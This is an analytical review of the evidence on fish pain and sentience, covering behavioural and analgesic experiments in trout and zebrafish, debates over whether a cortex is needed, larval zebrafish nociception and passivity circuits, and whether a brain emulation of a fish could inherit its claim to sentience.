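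Small samples make this worse. In Sneddon's morphine study, the effect on rocking barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The published before-and-after tests list seven degrees of freedom, which would need eight fish in a group instead of five, though this may be a reporting error. In *The efficacy of three types of analgesic drugs in reducing pain*, Mettam and colleagues tested three painkillers on trout at three doses each. According to Rose and colleagues, acid alone delayed feeding in only two of five fish, and Mettam's team made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. If a team runs 20 independent tests on drugs that do nothing, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Mettam and colleagues defended the small groups on ethical grounds, but an experiment too small to give a clear answer harms its few animals for little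 benefit.

Another weakness of the trout study is its morphine dose. The published figure works out to 3,000 milligrams per kilogram. Sneddon later said this was an error and the real dose was 300, which is still about 150 times what a small mammal would typically receive. Opioids have many effects at high doses, so the trout study alone cannot show that morphine worked by relieving pain. This objection applies much less to the zebrafish study, which used at most 6 milligrams per kilogram.

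Injected acid may also leak into the mouth and gills, where it could speed up breathing by irritating them directly. Rose and colleagues suggest adding a fluorescent dye to show where it goes. They prefer evidence from surgery, after which fish often recover quickly. Trout that were offered food half an hour after waking from an operation to insert a 12-millimetre tag ate within five minutes. Smallmouth bass with newly implanted radio transmitters went back to guarding their nests within minutes of release. Trout also have few C fibres, the slow nerve fibres that Rose and colleagues say cause excruciating pain in humans.

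The surgical evidence weakens the claim that fish feel pain as a human would after an operation, but it can't rule out pain altogether. Rose and colleagues themselves stress that badly injured soldiers and fighting elephant seals often show little sign of their injuries, so normal behaviour after surgery is weak evidence that a fish feels no pain. Koi carp, however, were less active after abdominal surgery, and butorphanol, one of the two painkillers tested, prevented this.

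The sceptics' objection to definitions is stronger. Many experimenters treat a response as evidence of pain if it is "more than a simple reflex", without saying what a complex reflex would look like. Rats without a forebrain struggle, cry out and push away a feeding tube with their paws, and these responses are plainly more complex than a knee-jerk. Mason and Lavery agree with the sceptics on this point.

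Rose and colleagues disagree with Mason and Lavery about what should replace the definition. Rose and colleagues want experimenters to validate a measure of pain by showing that it depends on the parts of the cortex involved in human pain. Fish have no such cortex, so under this rule no behaviour could count as evidence of pain in a fish, whatever an experiment found. Mason and Lavery's test is fairer, because a fish could in principle pass it.

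### The dispute since 2018

In their 2018 reply to the sceptics, Sneddon and nine colleagues treated the question of whether fish feel pain as nearly settled. According to Faunalytics, they cited distinctive changes in the forebrain and midbrain of fish during harmful stimulation, and argued that governments should protect fish even without full certainty. Diggles and Browman (2018), in *Denialism and muddying the water or organized skepticism and clarity?*, replied briefly that this added nothing of substance and referred readers to earlier critiques.

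Diggles and colleagues returned to the argument in 2024 with *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, which called for welfare laws to rest on validated, measurable indicators. It also criticised a 2021 framework by Jonathan Birch and colleagues, which grades the evidence for sentience by how many criteria an animal meets, including trade-offs and responses to painkillers. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. 2021 precautionary framework* (2025) argues that such a tool is especially useful where scientists disagree, because it links evidence to recommendations for precaution. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a guide to policy, but it does not answer Mason and Lavery's objection that meeting many criteria proves little if the criteria are red herrings.

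Opinion among researchers seems to lie between the two camps and to be moving somewhat towards accepting sentience. In 2016 the neuroscientist Brian Key published a paper arguing that fish do not feel pain. Mason and Lavery counted 43 published replies and found that 83% took no firm position on the question, though people who write such replies are not a representative sample. Birch (2025) writes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that the idea that all vertebrates are conscious has become less controversial among scientists, and cites the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness as a sign of this. According to the declaration, there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only "a realistic possibility" of it in other vertebrates, including fish.

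Some leading sceptics are also less certain than their opponents suggest. In *Debating Fish Pain*, a collection of letters from both camps, Robert Arlinghaus and Steven Cooke, who signed the 2014 critique, each say they do not know whether fish feel pain. Culum Brown, a co-author of the 2018 reply, accuses those who deny fish pain of being backed by the angling industry, while Arlinghaus denies that outside groups have bought his views. Cooke asks for a systematic review and meta-analysis involving experts from every side. Pooling the experiments could show which effects of acid and painkillers are real and how large they are. To learn whether any of those effects requires feeling, researchers would still need the experiments on unaware humans that Mason and Lavery propose.

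## Does a fish need a cortex to feel pain?

Nobody has shown that a fish needs a cortex to feel pain. Fish lack the layered cortex that is involved in human pain, and some neuroscientists conclude that they cannot feel pain, regardless of how they behave. But damage to the cortex rarely abolishes pain in humans, and even the leading sceptic accepts that birds may be able to feel without a cortex. It is also unproven that the midbrain can produce pain on its own.

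### Key's argument

Brian Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, argued from anatomy because he considered behavioural tests unreliable. His argument, in the journal *Animal Sentience*, has four premises:

1. Human pain depends on the cortex.
2. The cortex can produce pain because of how its cells are arranged and connected.
3. Structure determines function across the vertebrates, so any vertebrate that feels pain must have this arrangement or one that works the same way.
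4. Fish have neither.

If all four are true, fish do not feel pain. To support the third, Key lists functions that depend on the same structures from fish to humans. For example, the rhythm of swimming or walking comes from circuits in the spinal cord.

An earlier paper, *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (Key, 2014), gives the fullest account of the second premise. The mammalian cortex has separate areas for different senses, and many of these areas contain maps in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the body. Signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, arrive mostly in the cortex's fourth layer, and those from elsewhere in the cortex arrive in the upper three. Small columns of 80 to 100 neurons link the layers, and long fibres carry signals back and forth between areas. When researchers use magnetic pulses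 to disrupt feedback to the first visual area, people lose awareness of what they were shown. This is good evidence about sight, but it doesn't show that pain works the same way.

In his first answer to critics, *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016), Key stressed that these features are necessary for pain but not sufficient. Finding them all in a fish would therefore show only that it might feel pain.

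### Does human pain depend on the cortex?

Brain scans of people in pain show activity in many parts of the cortex. Devor (2016) points out in *Where is pain in the brain?* that the scans also show activity in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, yet people with a damaged cerebellum still feel pain. A region may be active only because it uses information about an injury, for instance to adjust a step after treading on a nail.

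Stimulating the brain directly is a better test. Electrically stimulating the visual cortex of awake patients reliably makes them see something, and stimulating the auditory cortex makes them hear something. In a classic series of operations, patients reported pain at only about 1% of the sites stimulated, although many of the sites tested were in areas associated with pain. Later studies produced pain at about 10% of sites in the posterior insula, a fold of cortex that some researchers consider the main pain area. A surgeon who had operated on more than 175 insular tumours told Devor that he had never seen stimulation there cause pain. Epileptic seizures that spread through the cortex also rarely begin with pain.

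By contrast, stimulating the spinal cord, brainstem or thalamus reliably causes pain. This doesn't show where the feeling arises, because the signal may travel on to the cortex. Devor's evidence considerably weakens the case for a pain centre in the cortex but doesn't establish one anywhere else.

Strokes in brain areas associated with pain almost never abolish it and often cause chronic pain. Surgeons have removed the strip of cortex that represents a painful limb, but this brought temporary relief at best. Carlton (2021), in *Do fish feel pain?*, describes a patient known as Roger, in whom disease had destroyed key regions associated with pain. He still felt pain and was more sensitive to it than average. Carlton reports that Phil Halper and colleagues reviewed such cases and concluded that no single region of cortex seems necessary for the unpleasantness of pain.

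Key answers that other parts of the cortex may take over. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain*, describes a study consistent with this. Patients with damage to the insula on one side could still report how strong and how unpleasant a painful stimulus was, although scans found no activity in the insula on either side. Their prefrontal and somatosensory areas were unusually active. Shriver concludes that a region can be necessary at first and dispensable once the brain has reorganised. But both of the areas that seemed to compensate were cortical, so the study doesn't show that people can feel pain without any cortex. Self-reports can't test that, because patients who have lost the entire cortex can't tell a researcher whether anything hurts.

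Evidence from some brain operations does support Key's view. After surgeons cut certain frontal or cingulate pathways, patients with chronic pain may report that the pain is as strong as before but no longer bothers them. Devor interprets this as the cortex adjusting pain that is produced elsewhere. But the unpleasantness of pain matters most for sentience, and these cases suggest that the cortex contributes to it in humans.

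Key also cites evidence from rats injected in the paw with formalin, an irritant. Rats with a disconnected forebrain still licked the paw, but morphine reduced the licking only in rats whose forebrain was connected. He infers that morphine works on a feeling in the forebrain. The drug may instead act on forebrain circuits that control licking, whether or not those circuits produce any feeling.

A weak form of the first premise is therefore plausible, namely that the cortex normally shapes human pain and may be needed for it. The evidence does not show that the cortex generates pain by itself.

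### Could other tissue do the same work?

Birds are the obvious test of the second and third premises because their forebrain has no six-layered cortex. Anatomists once classed most of the bird forebrain with the striatum, a deeper structure that helps control movement. Later techniques showed that most of it is pallium and that some areas resemble the mammalian cortex in origin or function (Husband, 2017). The earlier mistake is a reason not to rule out a function just because a brain looks unfamiliar.

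*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, the review by Mason and Lavery, objects that a six-layer rule would exclude birds, as well as reptiles, whose cortex has three layers. The objection is fair against a literal rule but not quite against Key, who accepts structures that do the same job. He thinks birds may qualify because clusters of cells in their pallium act like cortical layers and connect in column-like circuits. But if he allows equivalents, he needs to say how close they must be, and his list of features does not include a threshold. Segner (2016) asks at what point a mammal's cortex would become too simple for pain, and Mason and Lavery ask the same about a brain with 95% or 80% of the required property.

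Several critics offered analogies. Riccardo Manzotti, for example, noted that bats fly without feathers, and argued that some organisms may feel pain without a structure that mammals need for it. Key replied that such comparisons explain nothing until someone identifies the circuit that performs the cortex's function in a fish. That demand is reasonable, but Key cannot fully meet it for humans either, because nobody knows how any circuit, cortical or otherwise, produces a feeling.

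Georg Striedter gave the example of movement, where damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates but a fish can swim without its forebrain. Key answered that the spinal cord produces the rhythm in both cases, and that even a cat with a severed spinal cord can make walking movements in a harness. His answer partly supports Striedter. If mammals can keep an old circuit but come to need the cortex to use it normally, then paralysis after cortical damage does not show that other vertebrates need a cortex to move. Similarly, even if mammals need a cortex to feel pain, other vertebrates may not.

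The rival theories place basic feeling lower in the brain. Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals*, argue that amplifying a signal and spreading it through the cortex would not explain why it feels bad. They think the unpleasantness probably originates in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and nearby areas that keep the body's internal state stable. They had studied a patient who still had feelings after losing the insular cortex on both sides. They argue that Key's argument fails to rule out pain in fish, but they do not claim that fish feel it.

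Bjorn Merker also rejects Key's cortical view, and has argued that connected structures in the midbrain are enough for basic experience in humans. Part of his evidence comes from brain damage and anaesthesia. Damage at small sites below the cortex can remove consciousness, whereas losing the visual cortex removes only sight. But the brainstem may only keep the cortex awake, much as a power supply keeps a computer running without doing any of the computing.

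A third proposal concerns the optic tectum, the visual part of the midbrain. Gutfreund (2017) quotes Woodruff's claim that the tectum and its connections meet the anatomical requirements for sentience in fish. One requirement is an accurate map of the visual world. Key accepts that the midbrain and hindbrain of some fish have layers, column-like modules and separate areas for different senses, but he excludes them because he thinks they lack the necessary feedback and long-range connections. He adds that fish without a tectum still startle. This second point is weak because Key says that reflexes are no evidence of feeling, so a surviving reflex cannot show that feeling survives or that the tectum played no part in feeling.

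The dispute also affects how to read the behavioural experiments. Mason and Lavery dismissed many signs of pain because they assumed that rats without a forebrain feel nothing. If Merker is right, those rats may feel something when they lick a wound, and similar behaviour in fish would be stronger evidence of pain.

### The fish pallium

Fish have a pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the mammalian cortex develops. Its walls fold inwards in mammals but roll outwards in zebrafish and their relatives, which makes it hard to match its parts between the two groups. Key divides the fish pallium into five broad regions, none layered like a mammal's cortex. He thinks the uppermost, the dorsodorsal region, probably evolved from the same ancestral structure as the cortex, but notes that anatomists disagree.

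He argues that visual and other sensory signals spread diffusely through this region instead of forming several connected maps, and that there is no good evidence of repeated small circuits like cortical columns. He concludes that a fish could not tell kinds of sensation apart finely enough to have distinct feelings. That conclusion goes too far even if he is right about the anatomy, because an animal that could not distinguish a burn from a cut might still find both unpleasant.

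The evidence is clearer for the dorsomedial region (Dm), which researchers regard as the counterpart of part of the mammalian amygdala. The review *Integrated Behavioral, Genetic and Brain Circuit Visualization Methods to Unravel Functional Anatomy* reports that damage to Dm made goldfish worse at avoiding a threat they had already learned to avoid. The damage also impaired learning to avoid a taste. *Identification of a neuronal population in the telencephalon essential for fear conditioning* found that inhibiting a particular group of Dm neurons made zebrafish worse at learning to fear a signal that preceded something unpleasant.

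These results show that part of the fish pallium functions similarly to its mammalian counterpart. They provide less evidence about pain, because Roger's brain damage included the amygdala on both sides and he still felt pain.

Key's claim about missing feedback may be easier to test now than when he made it. An early abstract, apparently based on Fish Fire&Wire, reports loops between the larva's pallium and a deeper region. The larva's forebrain is still immature, but if further work confirms the loops and also finds them in adults, the fourth premise will be weaker. Loops alone would not meet Key's requirements, which also include maps and columns.

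### Fear memory in adult zebrafish

In *Individual differences in fear memory expression engage distinct functional brain networks* (2025, revised September 2026), Fontana, Hudock and colleagues examined how the adult zebrafish brain responds to a remembered threat. On the first day, each fish got used to a tank. On the second, the team added alarm substance, a chemical from other zebrafish that signals danger. On the third, they returned the fish to the same tank without the chemical. They tested 331 fish from four strains and both sexes, and compared them with fish that had received only the liquid used to deliver the substance.

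On the third day, fish that had been exposed to the alarm substance and fish that had not both froze at first, but most of the exposed groups froze more and for longer. Software sorted the fish into four types: those that mostly froze, those that mixed freezing with rapid evasive swimming, those that mostly evaded, and those that did little of either. The journal's assessment praised the study but found limited evidence that these types are distinct.

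The team then mapped brain activity in 87 fish using *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on after being active. Freezing was associated with widespread activity, especially in the cerebellum, in part of the brainstem, and in forebrain areas involved in smell. In the fish that mostly froze, activity in the pallium was strongly linked with activity in the cerebellum. In those that mixed the two responses, the lower forebrain had stronger links with areas that control stress.

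"Linked" here means that, across the fish in a group, those with more activity in one region also tended to have more in another. With 21 fish in one group and 16 in the other, such correlations can be imprecise. Two regions can also be correlated because a third drives both. *c-fos* builds up over many minutes, so it cannot show the rapid feedback that Key considers essential.

The study shows that a day-old memory of danger changes how a fish behaves, and that the response involves much of the brain. This counts against the view that fish act only by spinal reflex. It does not contradict Key's premises, since he accepts that the fish forebrain helps with learning. It also does not show that the fish felt afraid. Fontana and colleagues define fear as an emotional state, but they measured movement and gene activity, and Mason and Lavery list this kind of associative learning among the abilities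 that need no awareness. The alarm substance caused no injury, so the results concern fear more than pain.

### What theories of consciousness imply

*Global workspace* theories hold that a signal becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Key relies on this idea, but the idea counts against fish only if they lack a way to broadcast signals. In their reply to Key, Victoria Braithwaite and Paula Droege accepted much the same requirement but thought fish met it. *Recurrent processing* theories require feedback between brain areas, and whether fish are conscious is similarly uncertain under these theories.

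*Higher-order* theories are less favourable to fish sentience because they require an animal to be aware of its own mental states. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, similarly considers it absurd to attribute pain to fish if pain means explicitly knowing that one is in pain, but allows that circuits below the cortex might support a raw, immediate kind. This would still be sentience if it felt bad, so his position is less opposed to fish sentience than his title suggests.

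Theories that place the basis of feeling in the midbrain give the clearest support for fish pain, since all vertebrates have a midbrain. Bayesian theories treat perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of the signals it receives. Anil Seth thinks these theories, along with other evidence, suggest that if fish can feel anything, they can feel pain.

| Theory | Bearing on fish pain | A finding that would change this |
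|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | uncertain | for: harmful stimuli trigger sustained activity across the fish brain; against: a full adult wiring map shows no route for it |
| Recurrent processing | uncertain | for: feedback loops carry signals about injury; against: such loops are absent |
| Higher-order | unfavourable | for: fish reliably report their own internal state |
| Midbrain | favourable | against: awake people show normal midbrain responses to harm but feel nothing |

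How much weight someone gives each theory can matter more than any fish experiment. Suppose fish have a 90% chance of feeling pain if a midbrain theory is true and a 10% chance otherwise. A person who gives midbrain theories a 20% chance of being true should put the probability of fish pain at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Someone who agrees with that person about every trout and zebrafish result, but gives midbrain theories an 80% chance, should put it at 74%.

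Behaviour could help show that fish feel pain if it depended on awareness. Shriver points out that fish learn to avoid places where they were hurt, and that in mammals this learning depends on cortical areas involved in the unpleasantness of pain. He infers that other tissue probably serves the same function in fish. His argument needs evidence that the learning requires feeling. He cites research in which people learned to link two events separated in time only if they were aware of the connection, but Mason and Lavery report that some forms of this learning occur without awareness.

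Key and a colleague have proposed working out the sequence of neural steps that produces experience in humans, then looking for circuits in other species that could carry it out. Mason and Lavery consider this sensible but very difficult, because researchers do not yet agree on the steps.

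## Is a week-old larva likely to be sentient?

Nobody knows whether a week-old larva is sentient, and the case for sentience is weaker than it is for an adult. Larvae detect harm, react to it for minutes and behave differently when experimenters add painkillers to the water. None of these reactions clearly requires feeling, and nobody seems to have tried the more demanding tests on fish this young. The trout and zebrafish experiments on pain used older fish, with much larger brains than those of the larvae that researchers have mapped.

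### From adult to larva

An adult zebrafish has around a hundred times as many neurons as a larva, but nobody knows how many neurons feeling requires. A larva's forebrain is still immature at five or six days, and its memory is limited. According to *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, larvae mostly avoid one another, and social attraction develops only after two weeks. If feeling in fish depends on forebrain circuits that mature during those weeks, adults could feel pain while larvae do not. The difference in age matters much less if feeling depends on the midbrain and brainstem, which larvae already use to hunt, steer and escape.

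Unless fish somehow lose sentience as they grow, a larva cannot be more likely to be sentient than an adult:

P(larva) = P(adult) × P(larva, if adult)

The earlier example gave adult fish a 26% chance of feeling pain for someone who doubts midbrain theories and 74% for someone who favours them. If adults feel pain, say there is an 80% chance that larvae do too under a midbrain theory and a 20% chance otherwise. The doubter's estimate for larvae is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 16%, and the supporter's is 58%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that the choice of theory can matter proportionally more for larvae than for adults.

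*The development of sentience in juvenile animals* (2021), by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, argues that animals that must fend for themselves early are more likely to be sentient early. It classes most fish as slow developers, but zebrafish begin hunting within days of hatching. It also describes unborn lambs, whose sensory pathways work long before birth even though recordings suggest that their brains are mostly asleep. Working pathways from skin to brain are therefore not enough to show experience. A hatched larva is plainly more active than an unborn lamb, so the lamb example is a reason for caution about anatomical evidence more than an argument against larval sentience.

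### Acid and painkillers at five days

Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, including Lynne Sneddon, tested whether larvae react to acid as adults do (*Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion*, 2017). They put five-day-old larvae in separate wells, 25 to a tank, and let them settle for half an hour. They filmed the larvae for ten minutes, added acid through a hidden tube and filmed for ten minutes more. They tested each solution on 450 larvae in 18 tanks.

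| Added to the water | pH | Time spent active |
|---|---|---|
| Tank water only | 7.2 | no clear change |
| Acetic acid, 0.01% | 3.6 | rose |
| Acetic acid, 0.1% | 3.3 | fell |
| Acetic acid, 0.25% | 3.1 | fell |
| Citric acid, 0.1% | 3.1 | rose |
| Citric acid, 1% | 2.8 | rose, but not clearly more than in controls |
| Citric acid, 5% | 2.6 | rose |

The team interprets the increases in activity as attempts to escape, and the decreases as similar to how adult fish slow down after being injected with acid. Acidity alone cannot explain the pattern, because at the same pH (3.1), acetic acid made larvae less active and citric acid made them more active.

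The team kept other larvae in a painkiller for half an hour, then filmed them for ten minutes before adding 0.1% acetic acid. Aspirin at 2.5 milligrams per litre, lidocaine at 5 and morphine at 48 each prevented the fall in activity. Aspirin and lidocaine did not prevent it at 1 milligram per litre, nor did flunixin, an anti-inflammatory drug, at 8 or 20. Larvae in morphine at 1 milligram per litre became more active after the acid than before it.

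The low-dose morphine result makes the others harder to interpret. If morphine can stimulate swimming, a larger dose might cancel the slowing without relieving pain. The team had no control groups that received a drug but no acid, which would have helped to rule this out. It also did not add naloxone, as Correia's team had done in adults, to check that morphine was acting on opioid receptors. The acid may have injured the larvae, since water this acidic can kill them within hours. The team also analysed all 450 larvae as independent although 25 shared each tank, which overstates the precision of the results.

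Even without these problems, the experiment would fail Mason and Lavery's test, because animals that presumably feel nothing can also respond to acid, and morphine can weaken their responses. Lopez-Luna and colleagues wanted to show that larvae could replace adults in pain research, partly because European law does not protect fish this young. But the better larvae work as substitutes for adults, the less reason there is to treat them differently. The team acknowledges this problem and calls for evidence on how the larval brain processes harm and whether larvae learn to avoid it.

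### Does stress dull the response?

Mammals in danger often respond less to injury because pathways from the brain suppress signals from the wound. If larvae do the same, their brains regulate nociception as well as react to it. In *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, also from 2017, the Liverpool team lifted five-day-old larvae out of water for a minute, or exposed them for ten minutes to alarm substance or to caffeine at 100 milligrams per litre. The team then exposed some of them to 0.1% acetic acid. Each treatment was tested on ten tanks of 25 larvae.

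Air and alarm substance each made larvae swim more slowly and for less time. Diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, prevented the reaction to alarm substance. Acid alone made larvae swim faster but for less time, and lidocaine prevented both changes. When acid followed air or alarm substance, activity did not differ detectably from the starting level. The team concluded that stress and fear had suppressed the response to acid.

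That explanation is incomplete. Pain relief could explain why acid no longer reduced activity, but not why air and alarm substance also stopped slowing the larvae. Caffeine also abolished the response to acid, but it had no detectable effect of its own, so there was no sign that it had made the larvae anxious.

The published statistics are also inconsistent. For time spent active, the comparison between acid and control tanks has a Mann–Whitney U of 38 (50 would mean no difference) and a p-value below 0.001. With ten tanks on each side, a U of 38 should give a p-value of about 0.4, and elsewhere the study reports 0.44 for a U of 39. One of the numbers may be a misprint. According to the abstract, acid slowed the larvae's swimming, but according to the results section, it sped them up. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence that larvae have stress-induced pain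 relief.

### Choosing a temperature

The best behavioural evidence comes from an experiment that let larvae move away from the stimulus. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, put each five-day-old larva alone in a 20-millimetre oval pool that lay across two metal plates. One plate stayed at 28.5°C, the temperature at which the larvae were raised, and the other was hotter or colder. Over four minutes, the larvae avoided the half over the other plate if it was at least 3°C hotter or 4°C colder.

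Larvae treated with mustard oil, an irritant, avoided mild heat more strongly and chose water at 22.5–26.5°C over the temperature they were used to. Their normal preference had returned an hour after the team washed the oil away. This resembles how ordinary warmth hurts people when their skin is inflamed.

Buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller, eliminated the larvae's avoidance of both mild heat and mild cold without slowing them down. In larvae treated with mustard oil, larger doses had larger effects, and naloxone cancelled those effects. Four of seven other painkillers, each tried at a single dose, reduced the extra avoidance of heat. Ibuprofen, gabapentin and a drug whose target zebrafish seem to lack did not. Six drugs that doctors do not normally use as painkillers did not reduce it either, but two of them, atenolol and lamotrigine, slowed the larvae's swimming. Those two might have looked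 like painkillers in a test that measured only activity, like the Liverpool one.

Choosing between places seems more like expressing a preference than slowing down does, but a larva could do it without remembering or comparing anything. Its heat-sensing neurons respond from about 28°C upwards, and mustard oil probably makes them respond more. Larvae that turned back whenever these neurons fired strongly would gather in the cooler half. Differences in speed cannot fully explain where larvae go, because untreated larvae avoided cold water while swimming about equally fast in both halves. Experimenters could test for memory by setting both plates to 28.5°C and checking whether larvae still avoided the half that had been hot. Curtright and colleagues claim only to have measured nociception.

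### The circuit behind the response

Neuroscientists have traced part of the larva's reaction to harm to the hypothalamus, a region in the forebrain that regulates the body's internal state. The review *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes neurons there that make oxytocin, a signalling chemical better known for its role in social bonding. These neurons respond to harmful stimuli by triggering large tail bends through the brainstem. A larva has fewer than 100 of them. Electric shock and mustard oil activate them strongly, heat activates them less, and taps on the dish activate them least.

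Experiments also show that the neurons help cause the movement. Switching them on with light made larvae bend their tails, typically after a delay of nearly two seconds. Destroying them weakened the response to a chemical that activates the mustard-oil receptor. In one preparation, researchers removed the whole brain in front of the hindbrain and bathed what was left in oxytocin, and about five minutes later they saw a burst of the same large tail bends. The movement therefore does not need the forebrain or midbrain once oxytocin is present, and a model that reproduced the movement would not by itself reproduce a feeling.

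The larval brain does more in response to harmful stimuli than move the tail. *The hypothalamic NPVF circuit modulates ventral raphe activity during nociception* reports that these stimuli silence another group of hypothalamic neurons and activate part of the raphe, a brainstem region that contains serotonin neurons. Such widespread changes need careful interpretation, because in brain-wide maps made with a chemical marker of recent activity, average activity rose by about 14% after electric shocks but also by about 13% after food. In the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus with most of the oxytocin neurons, activity rose by 49% after shocks and did not change after food.

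Some theories place the origin of unpleasant feelings partly in the hypothalamus. If they are right, this contrast suggests that larvae might have such feelings. The contrast shows that the larval brain represents harm and food differently, but it does not show that either state feels like anything, since a thermostat also represents hot and cold differently.

### Giving up

The giving-up behaviour that Keller and colleagues modelled in a virtual fish is called *futility-induced passivity*, and in real larvae it lasts for tens of seconds. Chen, Duque and colleagues studied it in larvae with their heads held in gel and their tails free (*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, 2025).

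The neurons that signal failure by releasing noradrenaline drive both the struggle and the passivity that follows. Blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor weakened the struggle. Blocking another type, through which noradrenaline activates glial cells called astrocytes, left the struggle intact but reduced the passivity. Chen and colleagues found that the activated astrocytes release ATP, a molecule cells use for energy and signalling. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, reduced the passivity but not the struggle.

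This might explain the odd caffeine result from Liverpool, though nobody seems to have tested the idea. Larvae cannot escape acidic water, so part of their fall in activity may have been the same kind of giving up. The Liverpool experiment used about five times the caffeine concentration that reduced passivity in the later experiment. If this explanation is right, the test with acid partly measures whether larvae have stopped trying to escape, and a drug could restore their activity without making the acid less unpleasant.

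A press release from Janelia about earlier work on the same circuit describes fish with overactive astrocytes as "languishing in defeat". The experiments measured swimming and cell activity, which do not show whether the fish felt defeated. Stopping saves energy when effort achieves nothing, and the virtual fish learned to do it from a simple reward. The trigger need not be harmful, since a scene that doesn't move as the fish swims is enough.

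There is still some reason to suspect a negative state. Inescapable ultraviolet light, which larvae find aversive, also makes them swim vigorously and then become passive. Inescapable electric shocks make older fish passive too. The review *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* describes juveniles in which such shocks gradually activated more neurons in the habenula, a small forebrain structure, while activity in the raphe fell. It compares this to the "helpless" state of mammals that have stopped trying to avoid shocks. But those fish were older than the mapped larvae, and the shocks were harmful in themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about a larva whose swimming has merely stopped having an effect.

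Larvae can also shut down in a different way after intense vibration. They stop moving, respond less to sights and sounds, and are slow to right themselves when tipped over, according to *A cerebellar-prepontine circuit for tonic immobility triggered by an inescapable threat*. Stillness can therefore reflect more than one brain state, and an observer cannot tell from stillness alone whether any of them is unpleasant.

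If futile swimming feels bad, larvae might later avoid a coloured background where it happened, even after swimming there works again. Avoidance would not prove that larvae feel anything, but a lack of avoidance would support the view that passivity is only a control mechanism. This matters for emulation because the ZAPBench recording includes a period of futile swimming but no harmful stimuli, so passivity may be the best candidate for an unpleasant state in the data that modellers already have.

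### Learning and the missing tests

Besides habituating, larvae can form a lasting preference for the smell of their relatives by about day six. They can also learn to avoid places where they have been shocked, which is part of the evidence the Liverpool team wanted. But learning improves with age, so a result from a fish of two or three weeks would not show what a five-day-old can do. Even a clear result at five days would not show that larvae feel the shocks, since rats with severed spinal cords can learn to avoid shocks too.

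No published experiment seems to have given five- to seven-day-old larvae the stronger tests proposed for adult fish, such as reporting an internal state or learning an arbitrary action. One obstacle is training, because a larva that needed a week of it would be too old by the time it was tested.

Reviews of early-stage welfare do not fill the gap. Ramos, Balasch and Tort (2021), in *About Welfare and Stress in the Early Stages of Fish*, conclude that young fish are highly sensitive to many kinds of stress and that laboratories lack adequate standards for keeping and transporting them. They note that an overdose of anaesthetic, the usual way of killing larvae, often works poorly because larvae breathe through their skin. They suggest considering painkillers and studying their side effects. They reason partly that stressed larvae develop abnormally and produce unreliable data, which would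 justify better care even if larvae felt nothing.

Ramos and colleagues also write that larvae escape from "painful" stimuli, citing the oxytocin circuit and the Liverpool experiments. Those studies establish nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, but not whether larvae feel pain. Animal Ethics treats long-lasting reductions in activity as fairly good evidence of conscious pain, because reflexes are brief. But a lasting injury could also reduce activity without the larva feeling anything. The group is more convincing when it points out that very little research has directly examined at what age sentience begins.

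Few experiments have been done, so the lack of strong evidence for larval sentience mostly reflects a lack of testing. It would be good evidence against sentience only if larvae failed tests that sentient larvae would probably pass. Suppose someone gives larvae a 20% chance of being sentient, and that 90% of sentient larvae would fail the test in which fish report their internal state, because of poor memory, as would 99% of non-sentient ones. A failure would then lower the chance only to about 19%, while a pass would raise it to 71%. For an adult with the same starting chance but a better memory, which would fail only 30% of the time if sentient, a failure would lower the chance to 7%. Failures in adults would also count against sentience in larvae, since sentience is unlikely to disappear as a fish grows up.

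## Would a computer model of a fish brain inherit the fish's claim to sentience?

A rule that restricts models of vertebrate brains relies on an inference from the animal to the model:

1. The fish may be sentient.
2. The model reproduces whatever in the fish's brain makes it sentient.
3. So the model may be sentient too.

Extending the fish's claim to sentience to a computer model assumes that the evidence on fish covers the week-old larvae that researchers actually model, for which the case is weaker than for adults. It also assumes that whatever makes a fish sentient lies entirely in its brain, that a computer program can have it, and that the model includes it. A model that leaves it out would not inherit the claim, though it might still swim like a fish.

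### Treating the model like the animal

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that researchers decide how to treat virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain, by analogy with real ones. Researchers should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. This rule guides action under uncertainty and is not evidence that an emulation feels anything. It also gives the emulation only the protection that the animal already has. The analogy works less well for death, because deleting one of several identical copies may not end a life as killing a fish does.

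Sandberg bases the analogy on structure. Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes him describing an emulation as software whose internal causal structure is "essentially the same as the original brain". Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar definition, so the principle does not extend to a program that merely matches a fish's outputs.

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sets a more demanding condition. For him, a system is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify welfare risks and design precautions. He imagines projects that emulate ever larger brains neuron by neuron, including one called OpenZebrafish. He argues that the emulated fish would be a candidate if it showed the same pattern of behaviour that makes the real fish one. Birch accepts that sentience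 might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk assuming that it does.

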